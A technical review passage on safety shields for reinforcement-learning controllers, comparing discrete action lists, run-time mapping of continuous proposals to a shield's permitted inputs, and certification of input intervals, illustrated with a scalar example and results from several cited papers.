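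The experiments fit this account. On a cart-and-pole task whose reward penalises large actions, the bang-bang agent swung the pole up and balanced it, but kept incurring the penalty because it could not choose a small action.

This argument is weaker for a shielded agent. If the shield narrows the safe inputs to a range, a linear objective still has its maximum at an end of that range, but that end need not be on the list. In the cell [0, 0.2] of the scalar example, the safe range runs from −0.85 to 0.55, but the only permitted input is 0. The extreme inputs that work well in the benchmarks can also make safety impossible, as the list {−2, 2} did in the same example. Seyde and colleagues did not use a shield, so their results concern only reward.

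### Starting coarse and adding actions later

A coarse list helps an agent explore because large actions carry it further, while a fine list allows smoother control later. *Growing Q-Networks* (Seyde, Werner and colleagues, 2024) combines the two by starting with two values per input and growing to three, five and nine during training. The network has outputs for all nine from the start, and a mask excludes the inactive ones from both action selection and the Q-learning target. On tasks with quadratic action penalties and up to 38 inputs, the growing agent was competitive with two continuous methods and did noticeably better on some humanoid tasks.

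Newer work suggests that starting with a coarse set of actions matters more than carefully choosing which ones to add. Nooranbakht, Basiri Azad and Bödecker (2026), in *Selective Growing Q-Networks (SGQN)*, designed an agent that adds values next to those with high estimated returns and removes poor ones. It had the highest mean return on four of eight tasks. But adding values uniformly gave virtually the same results, and switching off the removal step changed returns by at most 1.1%. Starting with all nine values was less reliable. On a four-legged walking task, it lowered the mean return from 927 to 818 because two of five training runs went badly. All the methods compared use discrete actions, so the results don't show whether a continuous policy would do better.

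Neither of these papers on growing action lists includes a shield, and combining the learner's mask with a shield's can leave no action available. Suppose a learner starts with {−2, 0, 2} under the five-input shield. In the cell [0.4, 0.6] the shield permits only −1, which the learner's mask excludes. Synthesising a shield for just the learner's three inputs would not help, because that shield would have no safe cells. The designer could instead synthesise the shield for the full list and lift the learner's mask wherever the two masks together would leave no action.

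*When Do Discrete Actions Make Good Continuous Controllers?* (Yi, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2026) is the most recent comparison with continuous actions, and it comes from robotics. Robot policies were trained to imitate demonstrations, with each action coordinate either continuous or divided into 512 equal bins. On RoboCasa, a set of simulated household tasks, policies that refined their actions over several steps succeeded 53.9% of the time with discrete actions and 52.7% with continuous ones. Policies that predicted actions in one pass succeeded 38.8% of the time with continuous actions and 27.1% with discrete ones, but a technique that sharpens the predicted probabilities raised the discrete result to 49.2%.

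These results suggest that rounding an action does not always spoil precise control. They do not show that a coarse list is enough, because 512 values per coordinate is far finer than anything in the shielding examples. Six such coordinates give about 1.8 × 10¹⁶ combinations, too many for a table of successor sets.

### Jerky control and tasks that need precision

An agent that jumps between a few inputs can wear out an actuator and waste energy. Seyde and colleagues acknowledge this in the 2021 paper and suggest that bang-bang control worked in simulation partly because a robot's inertia smooths out abrupt inputs. Designers can penalise large actions or sudden changes, but the penalties can discourage exploration. When rewards were rare and actions were penalised, the continuous agents learned to do almost nothing, while the bang-bang agents solved the tasks.

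In the 2024 growing-list experiments, agents trained with an action penalty controlled at least as smoothly as a continuous agent trained with the same penalty, and their performance on the original task fell only slightly. A shield limits this smoothness, though, because where it permits only one input, the agent has to take it, however large the jump from the previous one.

Precision is harder to recover. The same 2024 paper reports that a robot arm controlled by velocity needed finer actions than robots controlled by force. A force builds up into motion, which smooths its effect, whereas a velocity command takes effect more directly. An agent whose action set grew from 9 to 65 values per input outperformed one fixed at 9 and was competitive with a continuous agent on average.

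The scalar example shows how the input step limits accuracy. Suppose again that the agent must hold the state at 0.1 with no disturbance. From state x, the ideal input is 0.1 − 1.5x. The nearest listed input differs from it by at most μ/2, so the next state is within μ/2 of the target. The agent can therefore keep the state within 0.5 of the target when μ = 1 and within 0.125 when μ = 0.25. The shield permits the nearest input in both cases. Adding −0.05 to the list would let the agent hold the state exactly at the target, but any small error would still grow by half at each step, so the agent would need other small corrections too.

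### Several inputs at once

If each of d inputs has n values, the agent has nᵈ joint actions. *Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning* (2026) gives this exponential growth as the reason simple discretization fails in high dimensions. Twelve inputs with nine values each, as on the four-legged walking task, give about 282 billion joint actions.

Both growing-list methods avoid the problem by treating the value of a joint action as an average of separate values, one for each input:

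Q(x, u) = (1/d) Σ Qᵢ(x, uᵢ)

The agent can then choose the best value of each input separately, and the network needs only 12 × 9 = 108 outputs. The decomposition is exact when the inputs contribute independently to the return and approximate otherwise.

A shield's table cannot be split this way. Suppose the two motors from the earlier example, each limited to −1, 0 and 1, must produce a total force between 0.9 and 1.1. The safe pairs are (0, 1) and (1, 0). A separate mask for each motor would have to allow both 0 and 1, which would also permit the unsafe pairs (0, 0) and (1, 1). The agent can respect the joint table by choosing the first motor's input and then masking the second motor's inputs accordingly, but it can no longer maximise each term separately. Yi and colleagues found a related problem in their robot policies, where independently predicted coordinates could combine into incompatible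 actions even when each prediction was accurate. The software still has to compute a successor set for every joint input in every cell, so decomposing the agent's values does not reduce the shield's computation.

### A ceiling on reward

More training can bring the agent closer to the best return achievable with the actions in P(c), but it can't recover any return lost by leaving out other safe actions. Every policy that chooses from P(c) also chooses from the safe action set, so the best return with P(c) is at most the best return with the safe action set. The gap may be zero, as in a task where the listed extremes are optimal, or large, as in a task that needs small corrections.

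This objection is not a reason to prefer a continuous agent behind the same table. If the shield executes only actions in P(c), the continuous agent and the shield together form a policy over P(c), so their highest possible return is the same as the discrete agent's. The continuous agent could still be easier to train, or the designer might want to keep an existing one. But its highest possible return can exceed the discrete agent's only if the shield can approve actions outside Û.

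## Mapping continuous actions to the inputs the grid permits

A designer cannot always give the agent a shared action list, because the controller may already be finished or may come from another company that has not revealed its parameters. Under the second view, the designer leaves the controller alone and corrects its output at run time. The controller proposes any value in U, and a small function between controller and plant replaces the proposal with an input from the shield's table. The main argument for this approach, given by Corsi and colleagues, is that synthesising a shield requires only a model of the plant. Most methods for verifying a learned controller directly either fail to scale to large networks or do not cover safety over an unlimited time, and all of them require the controller's parameters.

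The safety proof does not depend on the controller. Let σ be any rule that takes the current cell c and a proposed input u and returns a member of P(c), the set of inputs permitted in c. The plant then receives a permitted input at every step, so the induction that proves a grid-based shield safe still applies, provided the system starts in the winning region. The rule may also use the exact state, earlier inputs or random numbers, because the proof requires only that its output belong to P(c).

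Every such rule is therefore equally safe, and the choice between rules affects only how well the system does its task.

### Five rules and one proposal

In the scalar example, the five listed inputs range from −2 to 2. When the state is 0.3, the shield permits −1 and 0. If the controller's task is to hold the state at 0.1, the ideal input without a disturbance is −0.35, which is safe but not listed.

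| Rule | Executed input | What the rule needs |
|---|---|---|
| Nearest permitted input | 0 | A distance between inputs |
| Round, then check | 0 | A distance, and a second rule for failed checks |
| Random permitted input | −1 or 0, with equal probability | Only the table |
| Fixed fallback | Whichever of the two the designer stored | One stored input per cell |
| Best predicted return | −1, if the prediction covers two steps or more | A model of the task or estimated values |

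The nearest-input rule is action projection onto a finite set:

σ(c, u) = the û in P(c) that minimises ‖u − û‖

Choosing the nearest permitted input changes the command as little as possible at the current step. If the closest member of Û is permitted, the change is at most μ/2 for each input. Otherwise the change can be large. For example, in the cell [0.8, 1.0], where the shield permits only −2 and −1, a proposal of 2 becomes −1.

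*Keeping Shielded Data-Driven Controllers Safe Under System Evolution via Model Consistency* (2026) applies the same rule to learned black-box controllers, but with a set of safe inputs that may be continuous. In that setting, the rule leaves every safe proposal unchanged. For example, every input from −0.85 to 0.55 is safe from the cell [0, 0.2]. If the rule could use that whole range, it would leave a proposal of −0.3 unchanged and change −1.2 to −0.85. The table for that cell contains only 0, so both proposals become 0.

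A grid-based shield can easily find the nearest permitted input because its table is finite, so it only has to compare the proposed action with each permitted input of the current cell. *Realizable Continuous-Space Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes a shield that instead searches a continuous set with an optimiser and executes any safe action it has if the search reaches its time limit.

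Random replacement guarantees only safety. Krasowski and colleagues define it as drawing uniformly from the verified actions, so the replacement does not depend on the action the controller proposed. From x = 0.3, it sends the state to −0.55 half the time. Its one advantage over a deterministic rule is that it does not repeat the same choice forever, which matters when a system gets stuck.

The fixed fallback comes from early work on shielding. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017) describe a shield that passes a proposed action if the next state of the safety game stays in the winning region, and otherwise outputs an "arbitrary but fixed" safe action. They also describe an extension in which the agent submits a ranked list of actions and the shield executes the first safe one. Ranking does not help a continuous controller if the list is sampled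 from its policy, because all the samples are off the grid. The designer could instead rank the entries of P(c) by their probability density under the policy, but this requires access to the policy's internals.

Krasowski and colleagues point out that a fallback controller is the only feasible kind of replacement when a shield has no time to compute the set of safe actions online. With a precomputed table, the shield can look up the safe actions instead, so other kinds of replacement become feasible. A fallback also has to vary with the cell, because doing nothing (u = 0) is forbidden in three of the five cells to the right of zero.

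### Rounding is safe only if the plant receives the rounded value

The round-then-check rule rounds u to the nearest member of Û and checks whether P(c) contains the result. If it does, the rule gives the same result as the nearest-input rule, because a permitted input that is nearest to u among all members of Û is also nearest among the permitted ones. If it does not, a second rule has to choose the replacement.

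If a shield checks the rounded input but sends the original proposal to the plant, the state can leave the safe set. In the cell [0.4, 0.6], for example, the only permitted input is −1. A proposal of −1.48 rounds to −1 and passes the check. From x = 0.4, executing −1 puts the next state between −0.55 and −0.25. Executing −1.48 instead gives 0.6 − 1.48 = −0.88 before the disturbance, and a disturbance of −0.15 takes the state to −1.03, outside the safe set.

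Simulation could easily miss this error. The proposal −1.48 is dangerous only if the state is below 0.42 and the disturbance is close to its worst value. If the state were uniformly distributed over the cell and the disturbance over its range, about one execution in 200 would leave the safe set. In some cells the error has no effect. In the cell [0.6, 0.8], every value that rounds to −1 is safe, and in [0, 0.2], every value that rounds to 0 is safe. In the other three cells to the right of zero, some values that round to a permitted input are unsafe.

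The lookup can also reject a safe proposal. From [0.4, 0.6], the input −0.3 keeps every possible successor in the safe set, but it rounds to 0, which the shield forbids there.

The safety proof covers the rounded action because the software has computed its successor states. Executing the raw action is sound only if the software has also verified a margin around the permitted input.

### Corsi and colleagues' theorem

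Corsi and colleagues (2025) define run-time correction formally as a shield, a function S(x, u) that takes a state x and a proposed input u and returns an input. In each state, the shield is defined either for every proposed input or for none, and its domain is the set of states where it is defined. It must keep the system safe from every state in that domain, under every possible controller.

An intervention, their term for an override, is necessary if some disturbance could have carried the system out of the domain after the original proposal. A shield that makes only necessary interventions is minimally intervening. If C\*(x) denotes the inputs that the largest safe strategy allows at x, their theorem states that every minimally intervening shield has this form:

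S(x, u) = u, if u is in C\*(x)
S(x, u) = some u′ in C\*(x), otherwise

If an input u outside C\*(x) could never lead to a violation, adding it to the strategy would give a larger safe strategy, which contradicts the assumption that C\* is the largest. So every input outside C\*(x) is potentially unsafe, and the shield has to output an input from C\*(x). If the shield changes an input that is already in C\*(x), the intervention is unnecessary, because the original input could not have taken the system out of the domain.

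The theorem does not specify how to choose u′. Corsi and colleagues use the allowed input closest to the proposed action in Euclidean distance. They describe this as a heuristic without long-run optimality and call the best choice an open problem.

In the scalar example, the nearest permitted input can be the wrong choice. From x = 0.3, the nearest permitted input to −0.35 is 0, which takes the state to 0.45. There the shield permits only −1, which takes the state to −0.325. The ideal next input is then about 0.59, so the nearest-input rule executes 1 and the state reaches 0.5125. The distances of these three states from the target of 0.1 add up to about 1.19. Executing −1 first takes the state to −0.55, which is farther from the target than 0.45. But the permitted inputs that follow (1, then 0) bring the state to 0.175 and 0.2625, and the three distances add up to only about 0.89.

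### What the robot experiment measured

Corsi and colleagues tested their shields on a simulated robot that moves through a field of obstacles it cannot see in advance. They use the standard Dubins vehicle model, in which the robot moves along its current heading and steers by changing it. The state consists of two position coordinates and the heading. The speed takes five values from −0.4 to 0.4, and the turning rate takes 17 values from −4 to 4, which makes 85 joint inputs. Each step lasts 0.1 seconds.

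The safety property changes during a run as the robot moves and new obstacles come into view. For each position cell, Corsi and colleagues compute in advance a small shield for an obstacle in that cell. Computing a separate shield for every arrangement of obstacles would be infeasible, since even the coarsest grid has 400 position cells and therefore 2⁴⁰⁰ arrangements. At run time they intersect the permitted inputs of the shields for the obstacles in view. The intersection can leave a state with no permitted input, so they then run a short version of the safety game to delete such states and any others that depend on them.

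Each shield treats the border of the visible region as an obstacle, and when a new shield is due to replace an old one, the old one stays in use until the new one covers the robot's current state. The guarantee therefore holds for stationary obstacles that appear from outside the visible region.

The first version of the paper by Corsi and colleagues gives the settings and the time for the advance computation:

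| Cell size (position, position, heading) | Input step (speed, turning rate) | Building the abstraction | Synthesising the shields |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10, 0.10, 0.30 | 0.2, 0.5 | 2 min 12 s | 1 min |
| 0.08, 0.08, 0.25 | 0.2, 0.5 | 4 min 40 s | 2 min 35 s |
| 0.06, 0.06, 0.20 | 0.2, 0.5 | 9 min 35 s | 9 min 25 s |

On 70 random navigation tasks, updating the shield took between a fraction of a second and a few seconds per step on average. This was up to five times faster than solving the whole game again, with the largest gain on the finest grid. An update that takes a second or more would still be too slow for a robot that acts every 0.1 seconds. A shield for a fixed safety property avoids this delay because it needs only the table lookup.

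No run violated safety, as the construction guarantees, but some runs got stuck. Corsi and colleagues describe this as a known problem in shielding and leave it to future work, without diagnosing the cause. One possible cause is that the controller outputs an action that would drive the robot straight at an obstacle, and the nearest permitted input is to stop. The robot then stays where it is, so the controller outputs the same action and the rule selects stopping again.

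Plain Euclidean distance can make such stops more likely because it combines speeds and turning rates as if they had the same units. Suppose the controller proposes a speed of 0.4 without turning, and the only permitted inputs are to stop or to turn at 0.5 while keeping the same speed. The distances are 0.4 and 0.5, so the robot stops, although the turn would have changed its heading by only about three degrees in that step. If the designer divides each input by its full range, the distances become 0.5 and 0.06, and the robot turns.

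Corsi and colleagues did not measure permissiveness because, they say, it follows from the construction. By their own account, however, the construction guarantees it only relative to the abstraction. They could have used the three settings to measure how much permissiveness a finer state grid recovers, but not to measure the effect of the input grid, which was the same in all three. They also defined the robot's inputs as the 85 combinations from the start, so the experiment gives no direct evidence about continuous proposed actions.

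Rounding alone would probably have little effect on this robot. Rounding the turning rate changes the heading by at most 0.025 radians per step, and rounding the speed changes the distance travelled by at most 0.01. The shield already allows for disturbances of 0.02 radians in heading and 0.01 in each position coordinate. The shield would affect a continuous controller mainly where the inputs next to the controller's proposed action are forbidden.

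### Why almost every continuous action becomes an override

The set C\*(x) in the theorem can contain a continuous range of inputs, but a grid-based shield can only use P(c) in its place. Almost all actions of a continuous policy are off the grid, so a shield that follows the formula literally overrides nearly all of them.

Those interventions are not minimal in Corsi and colleagues' sense. At x = 0.1, for example, the shield replaces the proposal −0.3 with 0, although no disturbance could take the state out of the shield's domain after −0.3. The paper's guarantee linking the abstraction to the real system applies to controllers whose values lie in Û, and minimal intervention likewise holds only relative to Û and the state grid.

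*Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also requires a shield to leave every allowed action unchanged. It defines the shield over the same actions as the agent, so this mismatch between the agent's actions and the shield's cannot arise.

The number of overrides is therefore a poor guide to how a continuous controller behaves behind a grid-based shield. A more informative count separates rounding from correction, and records a correction only when the shield forbids the nearest listed input. Suppose a controller at x = 0.3 proposed values spread evenly over [−2, 2]. The literal override rate would be 100%. The correction rate would be 50%, because proposals between −1.5 and 0.5 round to a permitted input. In fact, 57.5% of the proposals would be unsafe from that state, so the correction rate is only an approximation, but it is much closer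 than the literal override rate.

### Jumps in the executed input

With permitted inputs −1 and 0, the nearest-input rule maps a proposal of −0.49 to 0 and a proposal of −0.51 to −1. From x = 0.3 and without a disturbance, input 0 leads to a next state of 0.45 and input −1 to −0.55, so a difference of 0.02 in the controller's output changes the next state by 1.

If the set K of permitted inputs is an interval, or any closed convex set in higher dimensions, projecting two proposed inputs to their nearest points in K never moves them further apart. Two or more isolated points do not form a convex set, so the executed input must jump somewhere as the proposal moves from one point to another.

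The executed input can also jump at the boundary between two cells. Suppose the controller always proposes −0.3. At x = 0.39, the shield executes 0 and the state moves to 0.585. At x = 0.41, the only permitted input is −1, and the state moves to −0.385. Sensor noise near such a boundary could make the actuator switch back and forth even if the controller's output never changed.

Stochastic policies lose their precision in the same way. If a policy draws its action from a normal distribution with mean −0.5 and standard deviation 0.02, its proposals are nearly identical. Projection onto {−1, 0} maps about half of them to each input, so the executed input has a standard deviation of 0.5.

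A rule that takes the previous input into account can reduce the switching. *Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning with Viability-Based Action Shielding for Hypersonic Longitudinal Flight* (Rastgoftar, 2026) uses grids for both states and inputs to control an aircraft's angle of attack and throttle. Its agent chooses directly from the finite list of inputs, with preference for admissible ones close to the previous command. A designer could adapt this to continuous proposals by having the shield keep the previous input, if it is still permitted, unless another permitted input is at least 0.2 closer to the proposal. If the previous input was 0, proposals of −0.49 and −0.51 would then both give 0, and the shield would switch to −1 only at −0.6. The rule is still safe because it always returns a permitted input. However, it reacts more slowly to deliberate changes and has no effect in cells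 that permit only one input.

### Choosing the replacement by predicted return

When the agent has learned action values, the shield can execute the permitted input with the highest estimate Q(x, û). *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* does this with a Q-learning agent. *Adaptive GR(1) Specification Repair for Liveness-Preserving Shielding in Reinforcement Learning* (2025), which builds shields from temporal-logic specifications, allows the action to be chosen either by an ordering, such as one based on Q-values, or at random. With a grid-based shield, the search takes little computation, since even the robot's table has at most 85 candidates per cell.

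This rule loses part of the appeal of run-time correction because it needs the agent's value function and so can't treat the controller as a black box. Many continuous agents learn a value function alongside the policy, but a supplier may deliver only the policy. The values can also be misleading if the agent trained without the shield, because Q(x, û) then estimates the return as if the agent could act freely afterwards, but the shield may restrict its next actions too.

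*Predictive Safety Shield for Dyna-Q Reinforcement Learning* (Jin, Krasowski and Vanneaux, 2025) addresses this second problem. Dyna-Q is a form of Q-learning that also learns from experience simulated with a model of the environment. Before each move, the shield checks whether the trained policy would stay safe for the next N steps, and if so, it lets the action pass. Otherwise, the software copies the Q-values of reachable states and improves the copy with simulated moves, in which the shield corrects every unsafe action. The agent then usually takes the best action under the updated values, but occasionally chooses at random to escape loops. The shield checks this final action too, so the safety guarantee does not depend on the quality of the predictions.

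Jin and colleagues trained agents in small grid worlds with five actions (four directions and stop) and then changed the map. In one test, new obstacles blocked the learned route. In the other, a gate on the route stayed closed until the third step. The table gives the length of the route relative to the shortest route and the computation time per step.

| Method | New obstacles: relative length | Seconds per step | Closed gate: relative length | Seconds per step |
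|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed fallback (stop) | never arrived | – | 1.000 | 0.747 |
| Prediction, N = 0 | never arrived | – | 1.073 | 0.862 |
| Prediction, N = 1 | 1.062 | 1.150 | 1.058 | 0.936 |
| Prediction, N = 2 | 1.046 | 1.764 | 1.050 | 0.965 |
| Agent retrained on the new map | 1.000 | 0.718 | 1.354 | 0.729 |

The stop action worked perfectly at the gate, where waiting was the right response, but it didn't help against a permanent obstacle. With no prediction steps (N = 0), the agent walked in a loop in front of the new obstacles. One step of prediction let it find a way round, and a second step shortened the route slightly but took more time.

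Jin and colleagues argue that the updated values converge to the best ones achievable under the shield if the model is complete, the horizon covers every state the agent could reach, the environment stays fixed, and the learning parameters are suitable. They give no such assurance for shorter horizons. Their shield also intervenes earlier than a minimally intervening one, since it replaces an action that is safe now if the policy would become unsafe within N steps. They chose this deliberately because, in their view, waiting until the last moment can make a system oscillate at the edge of the safe region or leave it stuck in a dead end.

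The experiment gives convincing evidence that a fixed fallback is weak, but its maps had at most 49 cells and a handful of actions. Jin and colleagues note that fine grids for continuous problems could make the method infeasible. The importance of the replacement rule also depends on the task. In Brorholt and colleagues' car-following test, four rules differed in cost by less than 10%, whereas in the blocked grid world the rule determined whether the agent arrived.

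*Data-Driven Synthesis of Probabilistic Controlled Invariant Sets for Linear MDPs* (Hashimoto, Kimura and colleagues, 2026) describes a shield learned from data. The designer does not know the system's dynamics, but assumes that the transition probabilities are a linear function of known features of the state and action. The method evaluates safety on a lattice (a regular grid of points) and uses a finite set of actions. If the proposed action is not among the safe ones, the shield can execute the safe action with the highest Q-value or, for numerical inputs, the safe action closest to the proposal.

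Their guarantee is weaker than that of a grid-based shield with a sound model. In its simplest form, the guarantee is that a safe action keeps the next state inside the safe region with probability at least 1 − ε. With ε = 0.01, the guaranteed probability of staying safe for 100 steps is only about 37%. The certificate for the region also holds only with a chosen level of confidence and requires data that the learner has not used.

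The experiments tested the method on a version of MountainCar, in which a weak car must rock back and forth to build enough speed to climb a hill. The car can push left, push right or coast, and the lattice has 6,000 points. Each agent trained with 30 random seeds, and a run counted as fully safe only if it had no unsafe step in 4,000. DQN is a neural-network form of Q-learning, and SARSA is a related method that learns the value of the policy it is following.

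| Agent | Fully safe runs | Runs that reached the goal |
|---|---|---|
| DQN, no shield | 9 of 30 | 23 of 30 |
| DQN, shield | 30 of 30 | 28 of 30 |
| SARSA, no shield | 9 of 30 | 23 of 30 |
| SARSA, shield | 30 of 30 | 20 of 30 |

The shield makes both agents much safer. Its effects on reaching the goal are too small, with 30 seeds, to show that it helps one agent and hinders the other. Hashimoto and colleagues suggest that the shield can block the large swings the car needs near the edge of the safe region. They did not compare replacement rules, so we can't tell whether choosing by value was better than choosing the nearest action. With only three actions, either rule would also have had few alternatives to choose from. They leave large and continuous action sets to future work, where an optimiser or an adaptive list of candidates would replace the search through every action.

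## Certifying ranges of inputs instead of single values

Every rule for mapping a proposal onto the table returns one of the few values in P(c), so it changes safe off-grid actions. On the third view, this problem comes from what the table stores. The designer can keep the state grid but store a set of continuous inputs for each cell, such as every value from −0.85 to 0.55. The shield then passes any proposal in that set unchanged. At run time it still only looks up the cell and, if the system has one input, compares the proposal with two numbers.

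The shield can permit a whole set of inputs if the software can bound all their possible successors within the winning region S\*. The safety guarantee stays as strong as before, because the proof requires only that every executed input keep all possible successors in S\*.

Certifying ranges can also raise the agent's best possible return. In the scalar example, a table of ranges permits the input −0.05, which holds the state at 0.1 when there is no disturbance.

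### Intervals as abstract inputs

The most direct construction replaces each listed input with an interval I. The successor set F(c, I) must then include every state reachable from any point in c under any disturbance and any input in I. The shield picks the interval, and the agent picks any value inside it. Because the shield does not control that value, the agent's choice is modeled as the adversary's move in the game.

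Girard (2023), in *Symbolic Control of Nonlinear Systems*, gives standard bounds on the successors under a single input. One uses Lipschitz constants, which limit how far the next state can move when the current state or the disturbance changes by one unit. If these constants are a and d, and the disturbance stays within w̄ of its middle value, every successor of a cell lies within a·η/2 + d·w̄ of the successor of its centre. An interval of inputs of width μ adds one more term, with L as the Lipschitz constant for the input:

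a·η/2 + d·w̄ + L·μ/2

If the next state increases with the state, the input and the disturbance, the software needs to compute the next state only twice, once with all three at their lowest values and once with all three at their highest. Every other possible next state lies between these two.

In the scalar example, suppose that intervals of width μ cover the input range without overlapping. From a cell with centre c, some interval has its midpoint within μ/2 of the ideal input −1.5c, and the agent may then choose a value another μ/2 away. The input step therefore counts twice in the sufficient condition for keeping every cell:

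1.5η + 2μ + 2(0.15) ≤ 2

With η = 0.2, this gives μ ≤ 0.7, half the limit for single inputs.

Intervals of width 0.5, centred on multiples of 0.5, meet the condition and keep all ten cells. In the cell centred at 0.1, two of these intervals, [−0.75, −0.25] and [−0.25, 0.25], fit inside the safe range. Together they certify every input from −0.75 to 0.25, of which the five-input table permits only 0.

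With intervals of width 1 centred on whole numbers, the winning region is empty. In the cell centred at 0.3, the single inputs −1 and 0 are both safe, but the intervals around them extend beyond the safe range of −1.15 to 0.25. The algorithm deletes that cell, the cell at 0.5 and their mirror images in the first round. The remaining cells form three blocks, each 0.4 wide. Even the shortened intervals at the actuator's limits produce successor sets 1.1 wide, so no successor set fits in a block, and the algorithm deletes the remaining cells in the second round.

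If a cell is losing when only the midpoints are certified, it is also losing when whole intervals are certified, because the successor set of an interval contains that of its midpoint. Certifying intervals therefore covers more actions but may leave fewer winning states. Overlapping the intervals reduces this risk. If the intervals have width ω and their midpoints are s apart, the condition becomes ω + s ≤ 1.4 in this example. Intervals of width 1 satisfy it when their midpoints are 0.4 apart, but this takes 11 intervals instead of five.

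The designer can also list single values and intervals together. The five single inputs keep all ten cells, and the shield also permits a wide interval wherever one fits, such as [−0.5, 0.5] in the cell at 0.1.

### Widening the permitted inputs after the game

Another way to avoid the loss of states is to solve the game with single inputs and consider ranges only afterwards. Once S\* is final, the software extends each permitted input in both directions for as long as the successor set of the extended interval stays in S\*. Extending an interval never shrinks its successor set, so the software can find each end by bisection. Ten tests locate an end to within 0.004 on the range [−2, 2]. These tests are sound because every cell in S\* already has an input that keeps the system safe.

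With five inputs, S\* is the whole safe set [−1, 1]. In the cell at 0.1, the input 0 expands to the interval [−0.85, 0.55], which contains every input that is safe from every state in the cell.

| Cell | Five single inputs | Intervals of width 0.5 | Five inputs, widened after the game |
|---|---|---|---|
| [0, 0.2] | 0 | −0.75 to 0.25 | −0.85 to 0.55 |
| [0.2, 0.4] | −1, 0 | −0.75 to 0.25 | −1.15 to 0.25 |
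| [0.4, 0.6] | −1 | −1.25 to −0.25 | −1.45 to −0.05 |
| [0.6, 0.8] | −1 | −1.75 to −0.75 | −1.75 to −0.35 |
| [0.8, 1.0] | −2, −1 | −2 to −0.75 | −2 to −0.65 |

If a controller at x = 0.3 again proposes values spread evenly over [−2, 2], the widened table passes 35% of them unchanged. From that exact state, 42.5% of the proposals are safe, so the shield still overrides 7.5% of all proposals unnecessarily. The state grid causes all of these unnecessary overrides.

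Widening starts from S\* and never revisits the deleted states, so it cannot restore them. With the list {−2, 0, 2}, S\* is empty and there is nothing to widen, even though continuous inputs could keep all ten cells.

When S\* loses states, the ranges in the remaining cells also get shorter. With the input list {−0.5, −0.2, 0.2, 0.5}, the corrections are too weak for the outer cells, so S\* shrinks to [−0.6, 0.6]. In the cell at 0.1, widening now gives a range of only −0.45 to 0.15, because every successor has to land in the smaller S\*.

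The software can repair this loss with an extra step. If some continuous input takes a deleted safe cell entirely into S\*, the software can add that cell back to the region and store the input. Here −1.05 works for the cell at 0.7 and −1.35 for the cell at 0.9, so the region again contains all ten cells and the ranges regain their full length. This step requires a search for new inputs and a non-empty S\* to start from.

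Some safe actions can stay lost even when no safe states are lost. A robot facing an obstacle may be safe if it turns left or right but not if it drives straight on. If the list contains only a left turn, widening adds the other left turns but not the right turns, because the unsafe actions lie between them.

With several inputs, the shape of the stored set matters too. In the earlier example of two motors whose total force must lie between 0.4 and 0.6, the safe pairs form a diagonal strip. The largest box inside the strip measures 0.1 by 0.1 and covers about 3% of the strip's area. Storing the two limits on the total force instead would keep every safe pair, but the table would have to hold inequalities as well as ranges.

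Girard's lecture includes an experiment in which a grid computation finds the safe region and another method chooses the inputs. A simulated robot that could not stop had to stay inside an area with sharp corners. The grid computation used 109,200 cells and 40 inputs and took about two minutes. A predictive controller, which plans 20 steps ahead and executes the first, then chose continuous speeds and turning rates. Its plan had to end in a box of cells known to lie in the safe region. With a target in one of the corners, an ordinary predictive controller had no feasible plan at step 13, whereas the guided controller continued. This supports the idea that a short list of inputs can be enough to find the safe region even if the executed inputs are continuous. However, the controller solved an optimisation problem at every step, and the scheme assumed no disturbance.

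### From robustness margins to input ranges

A range can also come from a single distance. In work on tolerance to disturbances, Ait Si, Girard and Saoud (2025, *Symbolic Control*) define a margin for each cell, input and target set as the largest amount by which the computed successor region can grow in every direction and still stay inside the target.

Take S\* as the target and let ε be the margin of a permitted input û. Changing the input from û to u moves each successor by at most L‖u − û‖. Every input u with

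‖u − û‖ < ε / L

is therefore safe from the whole cell.

Ait Si and colleagues' main theorem uses a different target, the cells that the successor region touches. They prove that this margin is always positive, so an abstraction built for one system is also valid for slightly perturbed versions of it. They call the margin free because it comes from rounding the successor region up to whole cells. The theorem also shows that the abstraction is no longer valid if, throughout some cell, the perturbation exceeds the margin plus the error in the computed successor region.

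The free margin certifies only short ranges of inputs. In the cell at 0.1, the input 0 has successors in [−0.15, 0.45], and the cells they touch cover [−0.2, 0.6]. The free margin is therefore 0.05, which certifies inputs between −0.05 and 0.05. With S\* as the target instead, the margin is 0.55. The free margin cannot exceed the width of a cell, so refining the state grid tends to shrink it.

Margins are also symmetric, although the safe range around a listed input usually is not. In the cell at 0.3, the margin of −1 covers inputs from −1.15 to −0.85, and the margin of 0 covers those from −0.25 to 0.25. The input −0.35, which would take the state from 0.3 to 0.1, falls between these two ranges. One more evaluation at −0.45, the middle of the safe range, covers the whole range. A designer who uses margins should therefore choose new midpoints after the game instead of using the original list.

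Ait Si and colleagues illustrate their method on a double integrator (a mass that the controller pushes along a line) and a mobile robot. Their examples concern disturbances, so they do not test input ranges.

### When one safe input certifies all lower ones

In some systems, a single safe input certifies a wide range of inputs without any margin calculation. *Efficient Synthesis of Safety Controllers Using Symbolic Models and Lazy Algorithms* (Ivanova, 2022) gives the example of a car that must stay at least ten metres behind another. If an engine force is safe, any smaller force is safe too, including braking.

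The argument requires an order on the states in which lower means safer. For the following car, a state is lower if the gap is larger, the car itself is slower and the car ahead is faster. The system must preserve this order and a similar order on the inputs, so that

x ≤ y and u ≤ v imply f(x, u, w) ≤ f(y, v, w)

for every disturbance w. The safe set must also be lower-closed, meaning that it contains every state below any of its members. A minimum gap meets this condition, but a minimum and a maximum gap together do not.

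Under these conditions the winning region is lower-closed as well. Suppose û is safe from every state in a cell and u ≤ û. From any state x in the cell and under any disturbance w, f(x, u, w) lies at or below f(x, û, w), which belongs to S\*, so f(x, u, w) also belongs to S\*. The table therefore only has to store the highest permitted input for each cell, which certifies every input from the actuator's minimum up to that value. The only safe inputs it misses lie between that value and the next one on the list, a range shorter than μ.

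Quantizing the inputs need not shrink the winning region either. *Real-Time Synthesis of Robust Controlled Invariant Sets for Monotone Systems* (Sonmez, Khaled and colleagues, 2026) explains that the algorithm only has to test the lowest input to decide whether a cell is winning, so any list that includes this input gives the same winning region as the full continuous range. This requires the system to preserve the order on the inputs. If it preserves only the order on the states, the winning region is still lower-closed, but we cannot infer from one safe input whether the others are safe.

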